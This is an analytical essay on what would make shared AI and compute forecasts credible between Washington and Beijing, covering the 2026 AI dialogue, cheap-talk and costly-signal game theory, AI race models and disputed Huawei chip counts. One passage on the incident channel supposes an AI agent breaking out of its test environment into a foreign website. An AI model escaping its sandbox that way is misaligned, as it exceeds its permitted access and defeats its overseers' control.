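# What makes shared AI forecasts credible to rival states

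## What a shared AI forecast is and what Washington and Beijing exchange today

A shared AI forecast is a dated statement about the future of artificial intelligence, or of the computing power behind it, that rival governments examine together, whether or not both endorse it. The idea matters most for the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading systems. The two countries have no publicly known joint forecast. Since May 2026, they have opened an official dialogue on AI risks and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, so one side now has a setting where it could show the other a forecast. Few people have written directly on whether the other side would believe it. Most of the evidence comes from work on verifying AI agreements, research on forecasting, and arms control and other negotiations in which opponents had to decide whether to accept common figures.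 Any lessons for AI from those negotiations are inferences.

### Three kinds of forecast

The forecasts that a rival would care about mostly concern chips, training runs or tests. With invented numbers, they might read:

- On 31 December 2028, data centres in China will hold AI chips equal in total speed to five million Nvidia H200s, give or take one million.
- Before 2029, no developer in either country will use more than $10^{28}$ arithmetic operations to train a single model.
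- There is a 70% chance that by July 2028 some model will complete half of a named set of programming tasks, each of which takes a skilled person a month.

The forecast about data centres concerns a state's stock of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Analysts count compute in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). The H200 is a convenient unit because it is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under US licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

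A training run is the process that produces a model, and its size follows from four quantities:

$$C = n \times p \times u \times t$$

Here $n$ is the number of chips, $p$ the operations each can perform per second, $u$ the fraction of that speed the developer achieves, and $t$ the length of the run in seconds. A hundred thousand H200-class chips, at about $10^{15}$ operations a second each and 40% utilisation, would perform about $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 100 days. A run of $10^{28}$ operations would be nearly thirty times as large. A forecast of the largest run therefore combines a forecast of the chip stock with a guess about how much of it one developer will commit to one model.

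The forecast about programming tasks rests on a capability evaluation, a test of what an AI system can do under stated conditions (which tools it has, how many attempts, how much time). This evaluation measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A better training method can bring forward the date on which a model reaches a given horizon without any new chips, so compute alone does not determine that date.

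A policy change can upset any of these forecasts. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A forecast made the day before of the compute available to Chinese developers might have been well reasoned and still wrong. A conditional forecast applies only if a stated policy or event occurs. If the forecast had included the condition "if US export rules stay as they are", it would have lapsed when the rules changed instead of being wrong. Because the two governments keep changing each other's access to chips, most useful forecasts of compute will probably have to be conditional.

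### Checking a fact and believing a forecast

In arms control, a declaration is data that a state reports about its own holdings or activities. Verification means checking a declaration or a promise without relying on trust in the state that made it. Some checks need the rival's consent. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors could go to a missile base, choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Other checks rely on national technical means, which are a state's own ways of observing a rival without its help, such as satellites.

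An inspector who doubts a declared number of existing items can count them, given enough access, but nobody can count the chips that China will hold in December 2028, because many of them have not been made yet. On the day a forecast appears, a rival who wants to test it can examine only its data, its method, and the forecaster's past record. Even if all three hold up, the forecast can be wrong. By the time anyone can compare it with the outcome, the decision it should have informed has usually been made.

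Suppose a government declares that it has one million AI chips and forecasts growth of 60% a year, which would give it 2.56 million after two years. If its rival accepts the growth rate but suspects that the declaration leaves out half a million chips, it expects 3.84 million. If the rival instead accepts the declaration but thinks the stock will double each year, it expects 4 million. The two doubts lead to nearly the same number but need different remedies. Inspectors could settle the first by counting chips. To assess the growth rate, the rival can look at past purchases, factory output and power contracts, and ask how the forecaster got from those to 60%, but it still has to make a judgement.

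A government might want its rival to believe a forecast for several reasons. States that distrust every figure about an opponent tend to plan for the highest plausible one, and a believable projection could narrow the range they consider plausible. Two governments that want a joint limit on training runs also need to roughly agree on when developers will reach it. A limit that takes three years to negotiate would be of little use if the largest run will exceed it in one. The governments may also want to agree on warning signs, such as a model passing a named test two years ahead of the forecast, that would prompt them to call each other. Rivals know that these uses also give a government a motive to skew the forecast.

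### From Geneva to the White House

The two governments had already tried once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. This is a discouraging precedent for presenting a forecast at such a meeting, because people who cannot evaluate its method have little to judge it by except their opinion of whoever produced it.

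The current process dates from Trump's visit to Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards spoke of a "protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors, and that on 19 May Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed the dialogue in interviews, but the White House had not formally announced it when Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* appeared.

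The US and Chinese delegations met in September. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, called the planned talks the first official bilateral discussions devoted exclusively to AI in Trump's second term. China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), said they were part of the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN. The AI dialogue therefore shares its leadership and timetable with the tariff talks, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that technical specialists meet regularly and keep export controls and other bargaining out of their discussions.

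Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange by November, and a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), refers to a dialogue on artificial intelligence "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

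The two texts are nearly identical except in what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". In the statement that Mint reports, China's Foreign Ministry said it attached importance to the US position and respected the US wording, but it kept using "artificial intelligence" itself. The difference is harmless in a diplomatic communiqué but would matter in a forecast, because two governments that had not agreed on what "super intelligence" covers could look at the same model in 2028 and disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

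They also disagree about what the dialogue is for. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the dialogue must not drift toward global governance. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Guo said Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and presented the bilateral talks as a step toward AI that benefits everyone.

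Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident the incident channel would cover and what kind of notification it would involve. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Until that happens, officials in either capital might not learn of an accident in time to report it to the other, even with a channel in place.

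### Shenzhen and the November round

Of all the official statements of 2026, Bessent's on 10 November comes closest to the subject of forecasts. Speaking in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, he said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems, and he warned against illusions about their differences.

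Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and made several statements about AI with very little detail. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough in it. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least some minimal limits but, when asked what "minimal" meant, said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

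Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the same day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. But neither government has publicly explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement is a promise about conduct, and so far it comes with no declaration that a rival could check.

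The November round of the dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. UDN reported that the round was set for 27 November and that preparations were going through the trade consultation mechanism. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the caption to Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month, without naming a day. It remains unconfirmed whether the delegations met on the 27th and, if they did, what they exchanged.

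The official statements that these outlets quote from Washington and Beijing don't mention forecasts, compute figures or the results of capability evaluations. Bessent's phrase about evaluating and testing covers methods, which the two sides could compare for years without revealing any results. Exchanging methods would still be useful groundwork, because knowing how the other side runs a test would help a government judge a forecast of when a model will pass it.

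The incident channel might contribute less directly. A notice that an AI agent has broken out of its test environment describes a past event, and if the agent got into a website in the other country (one of the triggers that Triolo thinks likely), the government there could check the notice against its own logs. A series of accurate notices would give each side some record by which to judge the other's word. It is doubtful how far that record would carry over to forecasts, because a government that is candid about an accident the other side can see for itself may not be candid about a national build-up of chips.

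Experts who spoke to VOA before the November round hoped that the two sides would at least exchange their assessments of AI risk. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called this conversation the low-hanging fruit. Such an assessment usually includes a rough forecast, since a government worried that AI will help terrorists build a biological weapon must have some view of when a model could do so. If the government wrote down the date and a test for that ability, the other side could examine the forecast.

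Such a forecast would require no promises and would fit the format that MacCarthy and Schonander propose, in which each government shares its perceptions and evaluations and neither makes its conduct depend on the other's. They also want to keep export controls off the agenda, which is harder when forecasting compute because any projection of China's chip stock must assume something about American export rules. The delegations could address this by making the forecast conditional, writing "if the rules of November 2026 stay in force" at the top, and leaving the merits of the rules to the trade negotiators.

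A shared forecast would still need data, and Trump said after the September summit that he was not looking to open up the technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said that the United States was leading by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people put the lead at two years. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, agreed that the United States has an advantage but said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. Trump named no model or test, so Beijing cannot check his estimate, and an American president has obvious reasons to give a large number.

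## Why a rival discounts a forecast it is shown

A Chinese analyst who suspects that Trump is distorting his figure for the American lead will find it hard to correct, because it could be too high or too low. A long lead helps Trump bargain, but an official who wants tighter export controls or a bigger budget gains if people think the lead is short.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

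A government might overstate its AI prospects to deter a rival, since the rival may avoid confronting a country that it expects to have formidable cyberweapons within two years. High forecasts also attract investment and strengthen the government's bargaining position, because a country that looks likely to win a race can demand more in return for agreeing to stop. These motives are inferences from what a government stands to gain, and there is more evidence for the opposite temptation, to understate its prospects.

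*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), written from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes a recent case. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close enough to the American frontier to shock Silicon Valley. Washington then argued over whether Chinese firms had copied capabilities from American models, and Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Xiao describes this as growing mistrust, but a Chinese official deciding what to put in a forecast could also conclude that looking strong brings penalties.

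The other reason to understate a forecast is to lull the rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what happens if foreign governments come to believe that AI will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way on everything that matters. Some of them might attack before it gains that advantage. A country on that path therefore wants to look harmless, whether it means to dominate its rivals or leave them alone, and either kind of country would present a modest forecast.

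AI companies also publish forecasts, which they write partly for investors. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private firm, as an extension of American state power. Chinese officials may therefore read an optimistic timeline from a California laboratory as a statement of American national intent.

Doubt about a sender's motives should make a listener give its forecast less weight. For example, suppose progress in the sender's country will be either fast or slow, and the listener thinks these equally likely. The listener sees a 40% chance that the sender is honest, a 30% chance that it will say "fast" whatever the truth, and a 30% chance that it will likewise say "slow". Hearing "fast" should then raise the listener's probability of fast progress from 50% only to 70%, and hearing "slow" should lower it only to 30%.

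If the listener instead knew that any distortion could only be upward (a 40% chance of honesty and a 60% chance of exaggeration), "fast" would move its estimate to about 63%, but "slow" would convince it completely, because an exaggerator never says that. Lawyers call such a statement an admission against interest. A listener that doesn't know which way the speaker would distort the forecast can't recognize either message as an admission of this kind, so it discounts both.

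### How much a sender with a known bias can convey

Even a listener who knows the direction and size of the sender's bias learns less than one might expect. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of this problem. Economists call the model's messages cheap talk because the sender gives up nothing to send them and nobody can check them.

The sender knows a number $\theta$, which the listener thinks equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For a forecast, $\theta$ has to stand for the sender's honest private estimate, since the sender doesn't know the future either. The sender chooses a message, and the listener then chooses an action $a$, such as the level of rival capability to plan for. In the version that MIT OpenCourseWare teaches, each side's loss grows with the square of its distance from the action it would like best:

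$$L_{\text{listener}} = (a-\theta)^2, \qquad L_{\text{sender}} = (a-\theta-b)^2$$

The listener wants to match the truth, and the sender wants the listener to act as if the truth were higher by $b$.

The sender can credibly reveal only which of several bands contains $\theta$, not its exact value. If the listener took every number at face value, the sender would add $b$ to it. The listener would learn to subtract $b$, the sender would then add $2b$, and so on.

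Call the boundaries of the bands $\theta_0 = 0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_N = 1$. A listener who hears that the truth lies in a band does best to choose its midpoint. For the sender to report bands truthfully, a sender exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so its favourite action, $\theta_i + b$, must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

$$\theta_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\theta_{i-1}+\theta_i}{2} + \frac{\theta_i+\theta_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

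Rearranging gives

$$\theta_{i+1}-\theta_i = (\theta_i-\theta_{i-1}) + 4b$$

Each band must be wider than the one below it by $4b$. If the lowest band has width $d$, the widths add up to $Nd + 2N(N-1)b$, and this total must equal 1. Since $d$ has to be positive, $N$ bands are possible only if

$$2N(N-1)b < 1$$

When $b = 0.05$, three bands are possible because they give $0.6$, which is below the limit of 1, but four are not because they give $1.2$. With three bands, $d = (1-0.6)/3 \approx 0.13$, so the boundaries are at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the listener's three possible actions are about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. When $b = 0.25$, the sender conveys nothing, because even two bands give $2 \times 2 \times 1 \times 0.25 = 1$, which is not below the limit.

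To put this in chips, suppose both governments agree that China's stock at the end of 2028 will be somewhere between 2 and 12 million H200 equivalents, and that only Beijing has a good estimate within that range. A bias of 0.05 then means that Beijing would like Washington to plan for half a million chips more than Beijing expects. Beijing could also want Washington to plan for half a million fewer. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, derives that mirror-image case. The bands come out as follows, in millions of chips:

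| What the sender wants | Low message | Middle message | High message |
|---|---|---|---|
| To look stronger by 0.5 | 2.0 to 3.3 | 3.3 to 6.7 | 6.7 to 12.0 |
| To look weaker by 0.5 | 2.0 to 7.3 | 7.3 to 10.7 | 10.7 to 12.0 |

If a sender that wants to look strong announced 5.2 million, Washington would learn only that the true figure lies between 3.3 and 6.7 million. Washington could infer a narrower range from an announcement that went against the sender's interest than from one it expected the sender to make.

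Three vague messages still cut the listener's average squared error by about four-fifths compared with hearing nothing. According to the MIT course, the sender gains too, because with these losses both sides prefer the more informative outcome whatever the size of $b$. But they may not reach that outcome. Dean explains that there is always another equilibrium in which the sender babbles and the listener ignores it, and neither can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Two delegations that expect nothing from each other's forecasts could remain in that equilibrium even if their interests were close.

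The model assumes that the listener knows $b$, which favors the sender. In practice, neither Washington nor Beijing knows how far the other would like to mislead it, or in which direction. The result is therefore better read as a warning about precise numbers from an interested party than as a way to calculate how much to discount them.

### When the sender can prove its figures

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom started from a different assumption and reached a far more hopeful conclusion. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that in games of this kind, a sender can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify whatever the sender discloses.

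Suppose a state wants to look strong and holds one, two, three, four or five million chips, each equally likely. If it doesn't show its records, its rival might guess the average, three million. A state with four or five million would rather show its records than accept that guess. Once the rival realises this, it takes silence to mean one, two or three million, and guesses two. A state with three million then wants to show its records too, so the rival's guess about a silent state drops to 1.5 million. A state with two million then does the same, and only a state with one million stays silent. The rival therefore learns the figure whether or not the state shows its records. If the state wanted to look weak, the same reasoning would run the other way, and the rival would take silence to mean five million.

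This stops working when proof requires revealing a secret. Suppose opening the records would reveal where a state's data centres are, and the state considers that as bad as appearing to have 1.2 million fewer chips. The states with five and four million chips still disclose. For the state with three million, disclosing is as bad as appearing to have 1.8 million, while its rival would guess two million if it stayed quiet, so it stays quiet. The rival can then no longer tell whether a silent state has one, two or three million. If the harm from disclosing is equivalent to 2.5 million chips or more, no state discloses, and the rival learns nothing from silence.

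Patell and Guest point out that American AI developers may hide details of their work to avoid teaching adversaries how to build more capable systems. Arms controllers have faced the same trade-off between transparency and security with missiles and warheads.

The argument also holds only if the rival is sure that the sender has the proof. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where governments have the authority but companies and universities have the frontier knowledge. A delegation that gives no figure for its country's largest planned training run may therefore be hiding it, or may never have received it from the company. Even full disclosure covers only existing facts, so the growth rate in a forecast would still be a judgement.

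### Signals that cost something

When a state cannot prove its claim, it can try to be convincing by doing something that would be too costly for a liar. Patell and Guest sort such signals into four kinds. With tied hands, a state bears a cost only if it later breaks its word, as when a leader would lose face by breaking a public promise. A state bears a sunk cost immediately and an installment cost later, whether or not it keeps its word. It bears a reducible cost up front but recovers it by behaving as promised.

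Their paper concerns promises not to use powerful AI against other countries, so applying it to forecasts takes an extra step. In their basic game, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, which lowers its payoff by $m$. State B then decides whether to attack before A acquires a decisive advantage, and an attack lowers each side's payoff by $c$. If B holds back, an aggressive A can gain $V_D$ by using its advantage, while a restrained A would gain nothing from using it.

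Sunk costs cannot separate the two types in this game, because an aggressive A gains more from reassuring B than a restrained A does and will always be willing to spend more on it. An aggressive A gets $V_D - m$ if it spends $m$ and fools B, and $-c$ if B attacks, so $m$ would have to exceed $V_D + c$ to deter it from pretending. A restrained A would never spend more than $c$, since the signal only prevents an attack. With $V_D = 10$ and $c = 3$, the signal would have to cost more than 13, but a restrained A would spend at most 3.

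Tied hands work better, but without revealing A's type. If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least $V_D$, both types make the promise and keep it, so B is safe but still doesn't know which type it faces. Patell and Guest find an equilibrium that reveals the type only if an aggressive A would rather fight early than leave its advantage unused. They also doubt that a loss of face could ever match the gains from dominance. A state that is shown a forecast wants information about the world, and a penalty that makes everyone say or do the same thing doesn't provide any.

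Reducible costs look more useful. A government that forecasts rapid growth in its chip stock could commit early to the power stations those chips will need. The stations will pay for themselves if the chips arrive, but sit idle if the forecast was a bluff. Construction therefore gives a rival some reason to believe a high forecast. A government has no equivalent way to support a low forecast, since the absence of visible sites may only mean that it has hidden them. Patell and Guest say that ruling out unknown AI systems might require tracking large amounts of compute across the country, which they call relatively invasive.

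One speculative proposal is that the United States might keep many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction it doesn't control, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its promise. To discourage low forecasts, a state could similarly agree to forfeit chips held abroad if its total stock exceeded its forecast by more than a set margin. But this would turn the forecast into a ceiling, and the state might refuse to offer one for that reason alone. Inspectors would also have to detect the excess. If they had an even chance of doing so, the deposit would need to be worth at least twice what the state gained by understating its forecast.

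Any such signal can also become outdated. Patell and Guest allow for a probability $p$ that a restrained government turns aggressive after the signal, through an election or a change of mind. If $c$ is the cost of fighting now and $V_B$ is the loss B would suffer from an aggressive A, then B holds back only while $p \le c/V_B$. If that loss is ten times the cost of fighting now, the signal no longer reassures B once $p$ exceeds 10%. A forecast of a country's compute depends partly on that country's plans, so a rival can doubt it for the same reason. In November 2026 a ministry may sincerely expect to buy a million chips in 2028, but its successor may buy three million.

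At the November round, either government would most likely present a forecast in private and give up nothing by doing so. Patell and Guest call private diplomatic assurances a textbook case of cheap talk, but they think a rival still gets some noisy evidence of what officials want when those officials stress the same goals over many meetings.

### Whether belief makes the race safer

A rival's belief in a forecast may not be a good thing. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI developers who choose how much safety to give up for speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the model's results as an information hazard, because developers who know too much about a rival's progress are more likely to skimp on safety, which makes a catastrophe more likely. The race is static, so a developer cannot watch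 its rival slow down and then respond.

Roussel and colleagues replace the developers with two states choosing between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and none from pausing. The choice depends on how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be for both, and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. The states are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. Certainty about the technology also encourages racing, because a state that is clearly ahead becomes confident and one that is behind becomes desperate. Moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational under more conditions, because neither state can be sure of winning a race.

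If this is right, a believable forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2029 and that the two countries are six months apart could be worse than no forecast. The same document might persuade both governments that a loss of control is likely or would be terrible, and in the model greater expected harm favours a pause. Which effect is stronger depends on what the forecast contains. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have affiliations with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its finding that uncertainty can help a pause is still worth taking seriously, partly because it complicates efforts to bring one about by sharing forecasts.

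*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models monitoring in more detail. Its players are two firms, although a footnote suggests the model may also apply to states. Each firm advances at a constant speed until it stops, and it can never restart. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. When a firm stops, its rival finds out only after a random delay. Each firm also thinks the other may be a "crazy" type that never stops. Trust in this model means the odds that the rival is rational.

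Rational firms can stop together at a known moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when the news arrives. Faster news makes going first more attractive because the wait is shorter. But it also means that a firm loses less if it breaks a joint stop by carrying on until it has proof that its rival has stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with parameters that let us calculate payoffs in multiples of a firm's current profit. A firm gets 10 if both stop at once, about 1.2 if both race forever, and about 0.7 if it stops and its rival never does. If news of a rival's stop takes 3.3 periods on average to arrive, a firm that keeps racing until it has proof of that stop gets about 4.4. If the news takes 0.56 periods, the firm gets about 7.9, and many firms would accept that rather than risk stopping without proof. The same reduction in delay raises the payoff from stopping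 first against a rational rival from about 2.4 to 6.0.

At trust odds of 0.09, or about one chance in twelve that the rival is rational, the firms can coordinate on stopping when news is slow or fast, but not in between. With slow news, an immediate joint stop is one possible equilibrium, and a race that never ends is another. Once the detection rate passes 0.43 (an average delay of 2.3 periods), the joint stop is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Going first becomes worthwhile, and coordination returns, only when the rate reaches 1.79 (a delay of 0.56 periods). Coordination still isn't assured, since the model's upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever at these odds is about 30% even with instant news.

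Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew the lesson "trust, but verify" from this paper. In *Import AI 468*, he called for ways to share and check information about AI development, which he likened to nuclear arms control. His lesson fits very poor or very good monitoring better than the middle of the range, where a partial improvement does harm. The thresholds should not be read as advice about real inspection schedules, because the parameters are illustrative and the trust odds are very low. States can also restart a paused programme, and Fudenberg and Koh say that allowing for this would undo some of their results.

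The model covers news that a rival has stopped, not forecasts. But if two governments updated a shared forecast every few months, each would check the updates for signs that the other's growth had flattened, so the updates would work as slow monitoring. Whether this helped would depend on how much the governments already trusted each other, and annual and weekly updates could have opposite effects.

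### What each side's own intelligence already covers

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that it hardly matters, because governments believe only their own intelligence services. On this view, Washington will estimate China's chips from satellite images, customs data and informants, and dismiss a Chinese forecast as propaganda.

Cheap-talk theory gives the sceptic some support. In the chip example, a bias of half a million was small enough, against a range of 10 million, to allow three messages. If American intelligence had already narrowed the range to 2 million, and Beijing knew it, the same bias would be a quarter of the range, and a Chinese forecast would convey nothing. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that a sender's messages can become less informative when the listener has an unbiased private signal of its own. One plausible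 reason is that a listener with its own evidence adjusts its estimate less in response to any message, so the sender can exaggerate more before pushing that estimate past the one it wants.

The strength of the objection depends on the subject of the forecast. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they reveal much less about a new training method or about when a developer expects a model to pass a particular test. On those questions, a rival is probably still uncertain enough to learn something even from a self-interested statement.

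A forecast can also be useful even if the rival doesn't believe it. Suppose Washington secretly estimates that China will have five million chips at the end of 2028, and Beijing presents a forecast of three million. Washington may keep its own estimate, but it now knows what Beijing is willing to put in writing. If the stock passes four million in 2027, American diplomats can point to Beijing's own document and ask about the difference, without exposing a satellite or an informant. Beijing knows that Washington has seen the forecast, so it can't assume that the difference will go unnoticed.

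Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Private intelligence cannot create common knowledge, however accurate it is, because each service hides what it has learned. Two governments that wanted to slow down together at a named threshold would need common knowledge of it, since each would have to be confident that the other was using the same threshold. That requires a single text, not two national versions like those that followed the September summit.

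## Checking the compute figures

A single text about compute has to start from how much computing power each country has today. The US government has no standing way to collect such figures from AI developers. It proposed a rule in 2024 that would have required developers to report regularly but never finalised it, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. China announces a national total but doesn't explain how officials calculate it.

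### Who holds which figure

Companies hold most of the data used in compute forecasts, and outsiders can see some of it much better than the rest.

| Input | Who holds the figure | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made at home | Chip designers, and the factories that supply their processors and memory | Product roadmaps, company revenue, imports of machinery and memory, the insides of a finished chip |
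| Chips bought abroad | Sellers, customs and licensing offices; for smuggled chips, only the smugglers and their buyers | Export licences, sellers' accounts, court cases |
| Computing rented abroad | The cloud company and its tenant | The building, but not who is using it |
| Data-centre power | Operators and grid companies | Satellite and infrared images, substations |
| Share used for training | The AI developer | Very little from outside the building |

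Inspectors can easily miss rented computing. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips through a cloud service in Thailand. If so, an inspector who counted every chip in China would have missed them.

Electricity use is a better check on the compute at a single site than on a country's total. An H200-class chip draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, so 100,000 of them need about 150 megawatts, which is hard to disguise at one site. But China added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025, according to IFP, and a data centre of that size would not be noticeable in national electricity statistics.

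The share of computing power used for training may be the hardest figure to get. IFP says that leading AI companies now use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve customers, but a rival has to guess each company's split. If the rival guesses 30% and the truth is 60%, it underestimates the company's training compute by half, the same error as if the company had hidden half its chips.

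### The dispute over Huawei's output

The best-documented argument over a compute figure concerns how many Ascend chips Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can make. Zafar reported in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* that Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce for industry and security, told a House subcommittee that China could produce no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025.

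Other estimates were soon much higher. Unnamed people cited in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* said Huawei had told customers it could sell 200,000 of its best chip, the 910C, by the end of the year and would keep about 100,000 more for its own cloud business. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, expected 805,000 Ascends of all types and called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". The market-research company IDC later counted about 812,000 shipped in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The research institute Epoch AI estimates 800,000.

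Some of this fourfold gap comes from counting different things. Kessler spoke of what China could produce, while IDC counted what Huawei shipped. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of export controls. Chips made with those dies are not purely Chinese products. Dies are also easy to confuse with chips. A 910C contains two dies, so the "up to 1 million dies" that Gulf News' sources gave for 2025 would make at most 500,000 910Cs.

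Revenue offers a rough independent check on the chip count. Huawei took in $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. That comes to about $9,400 per chip for 800,000 chips, or $37,500 per chip for 200,000. The higher count is much more plausible, because the lower one implies a price close to the $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for a far more powerful Nvidia chip.

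The forecasts for 2026 were further apart. Patel and colleagues expected China to run short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. They thought Chinese-made supplies would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The Japan Times reported that Huawei planned about 600,000, and Gulf News' sources said it also planned 100,000 of a newer chip. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascend chips. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher with a research arm, expects Chinese companies to ship 2.123 million high-end AI chips, more than half of them from Huawei.

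Epoch AI's breakdown shows why its figure for Huawei's chip production is five times as high as that of Patel and colleagues. It includes 750,000 chips that use a slower kind of memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models. Another 430,000 use up stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and 80,000 more use smuggled memory. Only 240,000 depend on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, almost exactly what Patel and colleagues predicted. They seem to have been right about the memory bottleneck but underestimated how far Huawei could design around it.

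| Estimate | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | At most 200,000 | | Runs the export controls |
| Huawei's plans, from unnamed sources | About 300,000 (910C only) | About 700,000 | Huawei wants customers to expect supply |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 from Chinese memory | Sell industry research; want tighter controls |
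| IDC | 812,000 | | Sells market data |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Its standing depends on its estimates |
| DIGITIMES | | Over 1 million | Sells news and research to the industry |

Readers can't tell from these interests which way to correct the numbers. A low figure supports the view that export controls are working and should stay. A high one can support either tightening the controls because they leak or letting Nvidia sell freely because they have failed. Patel and colleagues gave a high number for 2025 and a low one for 2026, and used both to argue for stricter controls.

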